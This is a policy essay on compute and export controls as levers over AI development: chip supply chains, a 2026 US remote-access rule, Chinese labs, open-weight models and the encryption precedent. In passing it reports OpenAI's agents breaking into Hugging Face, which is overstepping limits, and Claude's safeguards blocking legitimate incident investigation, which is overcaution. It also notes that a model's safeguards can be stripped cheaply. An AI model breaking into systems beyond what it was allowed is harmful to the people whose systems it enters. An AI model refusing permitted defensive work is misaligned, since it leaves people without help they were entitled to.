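Controlling compute can affect foreign labs that a US takeover of American labs can't. In December 2026, seizing every American AI developer would have given the US government no say in what Moonshot trained next, but the government could influence which chips Moonshot used. The evidence suggests that compute controls slow foreign labs' training. They do little about models that people have already downloaded, though, and a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective every year as training methods improve.

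### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other things a developer needs. Large clusters are hard to hide because they contain thousands of specialised chips and draw a lot of power. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, but they have no good measure of a researcher's talent. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. A chip in use by one person isn't available to another, whereas any number of people can use a published method at once.

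This partly answers the objection that AI has no equivalent of uranium. A state can't guard every copy of a model's weights, but it can guard the hardware used to train new models. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. The comparison is loose because ordinary businesses buy the same chips for harmless work.

They also explain that a government should intervene during training because training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, while a single copy of the finished model runs on a little hardware that officials would struggle to find. They don't think compute controls alone are enough. A specialised model for military use might need little compute and still be dangerous, and monitoring data centres could threaten privacy or concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring.

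### Who controls each link in the supply chain

Making an AI chip begins with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to manufacture chips that Nvidia and other companies design. Data-centre owners then install the chips, and cloud companies rent them out.

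| Link | Main companies | Governments with the most leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands, US |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google; Huawei in China | US; China over Huawei |
| Manufacturing | TSMC; SMIC in China | Taiwan, US; China over SMIC |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | US |

Sastry and colleagues give market shares that are now old, with TSMC making about 90 percent of the most advanced chips for outside customers in 2020 and Nvidia holding over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Bruegel's *Stack battles* puts Nvidia's share at roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and up to two thirds of installed computing capacity. Bruegel's figures for Nvidia are lower partly because they count all AI chips, including those Google designs for itself.

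Chip manufacturing still seems to be a strong point of control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that American and allied restrictions on equipment have kept SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, at 7 nanometres, an older generation of technology. Epoch AI finds an even tighter limit in the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

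The United States doesn't own the Dutch or Taiwanese parts of the chip supply chain. It claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, wherever they go, but it needs its allies to cooperate, especially on lithography machines. It could seize an American lab without any foreign government's help.

### Chip controls and the rule of November 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though not consistently. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce. In January 2026 the Commerce Department also stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began deciding case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy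 for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security required exporters to have an independent laboratory check every shipment and to provide a list of remote users in China and seven other places.

A policy change like this can undo a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates, according to TrendForce, that three million H200s would advance China's computing capacity by at least two to three years. Sales on that scale don't appear to have happened, since Bruegel says Nvidia has largely conceded the Chinese market to Huawei.

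Chinese labs could also get around the export rules by renting chips in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from 31 May confirming that the controls cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. An independent data centre could still rent to a Chinese customer. According to Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026), Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips through European cloud companies in early November, which American law did not then forbid.

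The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule that restricts access to compute. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Countries that tolerate evasion may face penalties such as import restrictions.

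Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, less than 0.05% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

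Even so, 760 chips could train a useful model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the chips could do that in about five months, but they would need more than four years for OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI speculatively puts at ten times as many operations. The rule is thus a much bigger obstacle to frontier training than to repeating what the frontier achieved two years ago.

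The same rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced export classification for model weights. The government was tightening chip controls while giving up a general control on weights, although it had used a special order against Anthropic's models five months earlier.

### Signs that the controls slow Chinese labs

Moonshot reacted to the new rule within days. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company dropped a $150 million contract for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia. At late October's rental price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, a Blackwell chip, that would have paid for about 2,200 chips for a year.

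Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects to go a year or longer between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. That would lengthen its average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before, because the lag grows between releases. If each model came out two months behind, for example, Moonshot would trail by an average of five months with a release every six months, and eight months with one release a year. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both figures, but slower training would probably put each major model further behind at release.

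This is a forecast about a complete loss of access, made about a week after the rule began. The bureau can still grant licences, existing data centres had most of their 90 days left, and Moonshot may find other chips. The scrapped contract is better evidence that the rule has an effect, though it doesn't show how large the effect will be.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American labs' improved defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the launch into early 2027 or later. The rule and the defences probably reinforce each other. Reuters found that Chinese developers use distillation partly to make up for a shortage of chips, so a government that restricted only chips or only distillation would give them more reason to rely on the other.

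A shortage of chips also limits how many people can use a model. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

None of this shows how much more advanced Chinese labs would be without the controls. After four years of restrictions, Moonshot still released a model about two months behind the frontier. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap between American and Chinese labs had changed little by April 2026, which would explain why the capability gap hadn't changed much either. It expected the compute gap to grow as American companies built much larger data centres. If so, the controls may do more to prevent Chinese labs from overtaking American ones than from following them.

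### Training on Huawei's chips

Z.ai offers the best-known evidence that the controls have failed. The company has been on the US trade blacklist since January 2025, which cuts it off from Nvidia's best chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family on about 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B processors and used no Nvidia chips at any stage. GLM-5.2, a model in that family, was about six months behind the frontier in CAISI's tests. Huawei also says the later stages of training for DeepSeek's V4 ran on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips.

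These are the companies' own statements. The report about GLM-5.5 fits poorly with Z.ai's statement, because if Z.ai trains only on Huawei chips, a rule about remote access to American chips shouldn't delay its next model. Perhaps the company rents American chips for experiments or needs them for a model four times the size, or perhaps the source was wrong.

Even if Z.ai's statement is true, its cluster was small by American standards. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs models at about 60 percent of an H100's speed. The 910C combines two 910B processors, so 100,000 910Bs would match very roughly 30,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. GLM-5.2 is therefore evidence that a company can stay six months behind the frontier with a small share of the leader's compute, but not that Huawei's chips would let a company take the lead.

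Estimates of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia depend on whether they compare single chips or total production. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the speed gap between the best Western and Chinese chips had been narrowing, from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold when Nvidia's B200 was competing with Huawei's 910C.

| Source | Comparison | Estimate |
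|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Speed of the best chip, 2025 | Nvidia 3 times as fast |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Computing power produced | Huawei at 5% of Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | Computing power produced, 2026 | Huawei below 4% of Nvidia |
| Epoch AI | Chip performance through 2030 | Huawei three to four years behind |

The Council makes generous assumptions about Huawei's output: 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

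Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking many of them together. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a system of 384 processors that draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable machines. Huawei's newer 950PR chip performs between Nvidia's H100 and H200, both several years old.

The controls may also help Huawei in the long run. Bruegel points out that they have given it a captive market, because Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips. Income from those sales could pay for better chips in the 2030s. The production estimates suggest that in the late 2020s, Chinese chips can keep a few labs running but can't replace the chips that the controls block.

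### Smuggled chips and training at several sites

*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models of 2026, partly depended on chips that export controls were supposed to withhold.

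Intermediaries make evasion harder to catch. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data centre in Malaysia. The November rule requires exporters and data centres to check for indirect Chinese ownership, but a customer that wants to deceive them can add another company to the chain.

A few thousand hidden chips would be plenty for a lab that wanted to repeat something like R1, but of little use to one trying to outspend OpenAI, which probably adds hundreds of thousands of chips a year. A cluster of that size would be far harder to hide, because someone has to build it, power it and keep thousands of machines running.

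A lab could also spread its work across several data centres. Chips that train one model normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections, which is hard to do between distant sites. Each site can instead train its own copy of the model for a while and then combine its changes with the others', though this is less efficient. Other work is much easier to divide. Separate experiments need no connection between sites, and in reinforcement learning, copies of the model at different sites can generate answers to different questions.

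The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance their work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster. But a customer running unrelated experiments at five unconnected sites, each just under the threshold, could apparently use the equivalent of 3,800 H100s without anyone needing a licence. The rule is open for public comment until January 2027, so the bureau may still change how it adds up sites.

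### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

Suppose a government limits every training run to C operations. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of k each year, then after n years the limit is enough for a capability that originally needed:

C × kⁿ

Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods halve the requirement about every 8 months gives k = 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. The ends of their range, 14 months and 5 months, give 1.8 and 5.3. The table shows how much more a fixed limit buys over time:

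| Years after the limit | k = 1.8 | k = 2.8 | k = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 28 times |
| 3 | 5.9 times | 23 times | 147 times |

With a limit of 10²⁵ operations and the middle value of k, after three years a developer could legally build a model that would have needed 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. To keep the same capability out of reach, the government would have to cut the limit to a twenty-third of its original level. If the bureau lowered its 760-chip threshold at that rate, the threshold would be about 34 H100s after three years. Four or five ordinary servers hold that many, so the rule would apply to universities and medium-sized companies.

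The constant k is a simplification. Progress has been slower for small models, which would make the limit last longer. But distillation can help a follower reach a known capability with less compute than these rates imply.

The erosion of compute controls matters most when the goal depends on a fixed level of capability, as it does in keeping novices from getting help with biological weapons. In a contest with China, better methods help the leader too, so limits on China's compute could preserve an American lead long after they had stopped keeping any particular ability scarce.

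A limit on training alone would also miss the gains from using more compute when a model runs. Restrictions on chips cover both training and running, but a user with one important problem can apply much more compute to it with only a few machines.

### Stopping training, directing compute and stopping use

A government could most feasibly use control over compute to stop new frontier training. A frontier run needs a huge cluster for weeks or months, few companies own such a cluster, and officials can act before the dangerous model exists. The US government could require licences for the largest domestic training runs, which would bind new companies as well as the current leaders. It would not have to merge rival teams or move researchers to new employers. It could also make all the American labs pause at once, which is one of Aschenbrenner's safety aims.

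The government can only slow such training abroad and make it more expensive. It would also need to know who was using the largest clusters. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report large training runs, that governments keep an international register of AI chips, and that several parties hold a veto over risky runs. They warn that some ideas of this kind still need fundamental research.

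Directing compute to a state project would be harder, though the government has some of the tools. The Cairo Review notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report large computing clusters, and it predicts that the government will direct computing capacity at a later stage of control. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so officials would have few owners to deal with.

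However, those chips are already running paying customers' work, so the government would have to compensate the owners and decide which businesses to cut off. The project would also need researchers who could use the hardware, and software written for Google's chips doesn't run unchanged on Amazon's or Nvidia's. Giving the chips to an existing lab on agreed terms would avoid many of these problems, and would look more like soft nationalization than a takeover. Taking compute from other American companies would also slow them down, which could lengthen the project's lead over them, but it wouldn't slow Moonshot.

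Governments have the least chance of stopping people from running weights that are already public. Tom's Hardware says that GLM-5.2, with about 744 billion parameters, needs a company-grade cluster or a workstation with a lot of memory. One server with eight B300 chips is enough, and renting one costs about $58 an hour at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour. Epoch spent about $1,000 on each of GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox, enough to rent such a server for about 17 hours.

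Officials would have to pick out these short, small rentals from the ordinary business of every cloud company in the world. They would also have to deal with Huawei's chips and those that private buyers already own. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls, partly to protect privacy. Smaller models that run on a gaming card would be even harder to control.

Chip controls can limit how many copies of a released model someone runs at once. A criminal group could still find a browser flaw with a few copies, but a rival state might be unable to run 100,000 copies as AI researchers. Epoch AI expects the number of copies to matter more as AI speeds up AI research, because companies with more chips can run more copies of their best models to do that research. Chip controls are therefore valuable to a government worried about a rival's progress, even when the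 rival has the weights.

### Cloud companies as a point of control

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a few cloud companies could slow or stop them. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much compute they use, and it can disconnect them within minutes. The November rule already relies on this by requiring data centres to check who their customers are and apply for licences.

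Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with chips, exerted another kind of influence in June by warning officials about Fable 5's safeguards the day before the government restricted the model. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, deciding with labs and governments which models the public gets.

The episode supports this only in part. Amazon found the flaw by testing a publicly sold model, so it didn't need its position as a chip supplier. Its close contact with the White House probably mattered more. Anthropic disabled the models itself, so nobody used Amazon's power to turn off the machines.

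That power would matter if a lab refused to obey. If Anthropic had ignored the government's letter, officials could have tried ordering Amazon and Google to stop running the models. They would have needed both companies to comply, since a lab that loses one supplier can move at least some of its work to another.

However, cloud companies aren't neutral. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with chips while making their own models, and Amazon has also invested in Anthropic. Either might report a rival's problem more readily than its own, or hesitate to act against a company it had invested in, so a government relying on their warnings would need its own testers to check them. The arrangement also works badly for companies that own their chips, such as Meta.

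A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer does more easily than it can tell what the computing is for. A thousand chips might be training a new model, running an existing one or forecasting the weather. The government would learn more by inspecting the work itself, but customers would object to exposing trade secrets and personal data. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to monitor computing without revealing its contents.

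Foreign data centres have to give up business to comply with the new rule, so their willingness to comply will depend partly on whether other customers replace the Chinese ones. The Business Times links to a report that Asian operators were already approaching American clients in November, and the rental price of a B300 fell 7 percent in less than a month. If American labs rent the capacity that Chinese customers give up, the rule will increase their compute as well as reducing their Chinese competitors'. If the chips stand idle, the operators will have more reason to accept a customer whose owners they can't fully identify.

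## What controlling the whole ecosystem would require

People can still run a model they have already downloaded or use a method they have already read about, even if a government seizes labs and limits access to chips. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would also have to control who publishes weights, who hosts and uses them, what researchers publish and where they work.

| Control | Who it would bind | How officials could enforce it | What it would miss |
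|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers | Licences and penalties | Weights already public; foreign developers |
| Hosting weights | Model libraries, cloud companies | Removal orders, liability | Foreign hosts, private copies |
| Using foreign models | Contractors, infrastructure operators, perhaps all companies | Contract terms, audits | Renamed models, criminals, users abroad |
| Distillation | Customers and resellers of closed models | Identity checks, sanctions | Saved and purchased transcripts |
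| Publishing research | Researchers and their employers | Classification, secrecy orders | Foreign papers, independent discovery |
| Changing jobs | Researchers and their employers | Clearances, export rules | Knowledge people have already shared |

By December 2026 the United States had adopted very little of this. Officials wanted an early look at American models, and lawmakers wanted to keep Chinese models out of sensitive work and encourage American companies to publish more open weights.

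### Limits on publishing weights

A limit on publication has to take effect before the developer uploads the file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of release based on a model's assessed risk, instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed.

The United States came closest to a general control on weights with the export classification of January 2025, which it never enforced and then cancelled in November 2026. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that even that rule exempted published weights. A practical reason for the exemption is that an exporter normally seeks a licence to supply a known customer, but anyone can download a public file anonymously. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users were.

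*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, doesn't fill the gap. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises compulsory licensing for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models.

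The order doesn't mention open weights, but its definition depends on what a model can do, so an American open-weight model could qualify, and its developer could submit it for testing. The preview matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Officials who find a problem with a closed model after release can still try to get it withdrawn, as they did with Fable 5, but the preview is their last chance to act on an open-weight model. Even then, the order gives them no power to stop publication. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall outside it.

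The order also tells agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and coordinate repairs. This would help even if publication continued, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use.

### Hosting and using Chinese models

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning from Congress because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to trace than radios, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another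 product without disclosing its origin.

The investigation used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

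That detail limits what sanctions can do. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were "on the table", according to Lawfare, but sanctions mostly work by blocking payments and contracts, and here there were none to block. A ban on the software would also work less well than it has for other products, because a downloaded model keeps working without its developer's help. When the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, it also cut off the updates, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless.

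The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These bans are enforceable because contractors and utilities already answer to the government. A bill of materials would help honest companies comply, but a supplier that had renamed a model could leave it off the list.

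Removing an AI model is probably easier than the Huawei comparison suggests. The chairmen themselves say that replacing a model can take months, and the customers who lost Fable 5 in June had other models available immediately. A company that has spent a year adapting Qwen to its own data would have a harder time, but it would not have to replace equipment on cell towers.

The recommendations could reduce American dependence on Chinese companies, but they would not keep dangerous abilities from criminals or anyone else, because procurement rules don't affect who downloads a model. The chairmen report that an unnamed American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That finding comes from a competitor and may be exaggerated. The chairmen add that a few thousand dollars' worth of compute is enough to remove the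 model's safeguards. They also cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks and financial companies, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Controls on hosts would reach more users. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through a hosting company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims, but it too focuses on the firms that provide access to models.

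An order to remove the weights themselves would achieve less. Anyone can download GLM-5.3's weights from Hugging Face, which is based in New York, so the US government could order it to take them down. But people could still get them from ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China, or copy them from one another. Removal would inconvenience casual users more than well-organised attackers.

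### The Sanders–Casar bill

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. They announced it on 3 September, before its full text was out (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), and it has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a way to review models. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

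The bill defines superintelligence broadly enough to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. The second part could be especially hard on open-weight developers, who would have to consider every easy modification anyone might make, while a company with a closed model can limit what customers change.

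This would be prohibition rather than nationalization, since the state would stop the work instead of taking it over. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which is feasible if one company has the weights in its own data centres. If the weights were public, officials could delete only the copies they found. The US government also can't imprison Moonshot's researchers in Beijing. The sponsors recognise this, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a duty to seek agreements to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world.

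### The case for leaving open models alone

Industry had organised before either proposal appeared. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic is the only large American developer missing from the list.

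Many signers have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent them out. DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation, also signed. But the letter concedes that a developer loses control of open weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

The main security argument for open-weight models is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, it first tried Claude, but Claude's safeguards blocked much of the work because studying an attack looked the same as launching one. Hugging Face then used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened. A ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face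 of a tool it needed.

The example is weaker as an argument for publishing the next, more capable model. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview without publishing its weights, and a closed developer could give vetted investigators a version that refuses less. Tech Policy Press argues that bans on open models are a terrible idea, but that the developers of these models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. That seems right to me in outline but is hard to apply. A developer can test the model or remove dangerous training data before release, but it can't monitor users afterwards.

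Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the lobbying continued into December, when the Business Software Alliance urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models. Lawmakers already wanted more American ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote them while publicising the risks of Chinese models. A government that promotes its country's open models is competing to supply the technology, and would find it hard to keep that technology scarce at the same time.

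Adam Thierer makes a broader case against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees markets as a process of discovery in which firms try different ideas and customers find out which ones work. Under nationalization, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He rejects equity stakes and profit-sharing deals for the same reason, and prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

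This is a good argument against having officials run research, and the spread of capability strengthens it because more firms are trying more ideas. It is less persuasive as an argument against restricting the release of dangerous models. A disappointing product mostly hurts its maker and customers, but a model that helps someone attack a hospital harms people who never chose to use it. Thierer's preference for general rules is compatible with limiting such releases, so the disagreement is partly about how dangerous the models are.

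### Research, distillation and staff

The United States has tried to control ideas before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. In 1979 the government used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case months later, after other publications had printed similar information. A reader of the article still couldn't build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, so control of the bomb didn't depend on secrecy alone.

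A similar law for AI could bind American researchers, their employers and publishers. Officials would have to decide which results were dangerous, even though a better way to train a medical model may also improve a hacking model. Researchers in China and Europe could still publish the same ideas, and an American lab that kept a method secret might never learn that a rival had found it independently.

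Controls on staff would work best inside a project that required security clearances. In the rest of the industry, they would go against established practice. California, where most of the leading labs are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Federal export rules can restrict what a company shares with its foreign employees, as Anthropic found in June, but they might push those employees to work abroad.

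Unlawful distillation is hard to define because developers routinely train models on other models' outputs, often with permission. The July letter asks lawmakers not to confuse this practice with unlawful extraction from closed models. A workable law would probably have to target fraudulent accounts and breaches of contract. It could bind resellers and American customers, and sanctions might deter some foreign labs. But prosecutors would need the developers' private records to prove most cases.

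### The encryption precedent

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Americans could use it freely at home, but exporting it required a licence from the State Department, which generally approved mass-market products only if their keys were short. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. The usual export limit was 40 bits, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys, and each additional bit doubles the number. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez tried enough of them to break a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations. Breaking the American version's 128-bit keys the same way would have taken 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as much work.

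Strong encryption software spread abroad anyway. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and people soon put it on the internet, where foreigners could copy it. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. The export rules didn't cover books, so in 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

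The distinction between paper and disks was also challenged in court. The State Department allowed exports of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not of a disk containing source code from the book. The engineer Philip Karn sued and lost in a district court in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, who had wanted to publish an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, won before a federal appeals panel, which ruled in 1999 that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew that decision to hear the case again, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

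By then the government had given up most of the controls. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to Commerce Department control. In January 2000 new rules allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a review, and let people publish source code online if they notified the government. The controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, but people who badly wanted it could get it. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use the short keys that the controls had required for export.

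A government can't retrieve the copies of published weights, just as it couldn't retrieve the copies of PGP. The weights are too large to print, but people can still send them over the internet. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over three hours.

One programmer could write PGP, however, and an ordinary home computer could run it, whereas a frontier AI model requires a costly training run on thousands of chips. A good encryption program also remains useful for decades, while an AI model falls behind the frontier within months, and someone must pay to train its successor. A state therefore has a chance to slow the next AI model that it never had with encryption programs. The precedent is strong evidence that released weights will spread despite controls, but much weaker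 evidence that controls on training would fail.

The court cases may not fully apply to model weights either. Bernstein's argument relied on programmers reading source code and using it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read 744 billion numbers that way, so a court might give weights less protection. Papers that explain how to train a model are plainly speech, and a ban on them would be much harder to defend in court.

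### China's control over its own labs

Any American control on publication also depends on what other governments do. China's government has the most power over the best open-weight models. Just Security warns that shutting down US open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, an earlier US government analysis, raised the possibility that other states would respond with their own restrictions and split the internet further.

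Paul Triolo calls China's approach "state steering" in his essay in The Cairo Review. Beijing can influence a lab through party channels, security reviews, data rules, compulsory model registration, government purchases and access to state-backed computing, so it has less need to seize one. Seizure could also weaken a lab, because labs depend on skilled engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. If its best people left, the lab could fall behind even with plenty of state-owned chips.

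Triolo expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Beijing might also act if American labs reached a dangerous capability first, or if Chinese labs relied too heavily on foreign computing. Even then, he expects it to tighten licences, require labs to give the government access, and limit foreign use before formally seizing a lab. He concludes that China may be further from nationalization than many Americans assume, but closer than the United States to directing what its labs do.

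So far Beijing has mostly encouraged open releases. The House chairmen say that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But they also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. In October Beijing announced draft export controls. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Washington think tank CNAS read them as a possible shift away from open weights.

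Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 is much weaker evidence of such a shift. The company published the weights on 28 August, after the planned two weeks of safety testing, according to ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026). The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). That is a notable change in how a company releases models, but Z.ai described the delay as its own decision.

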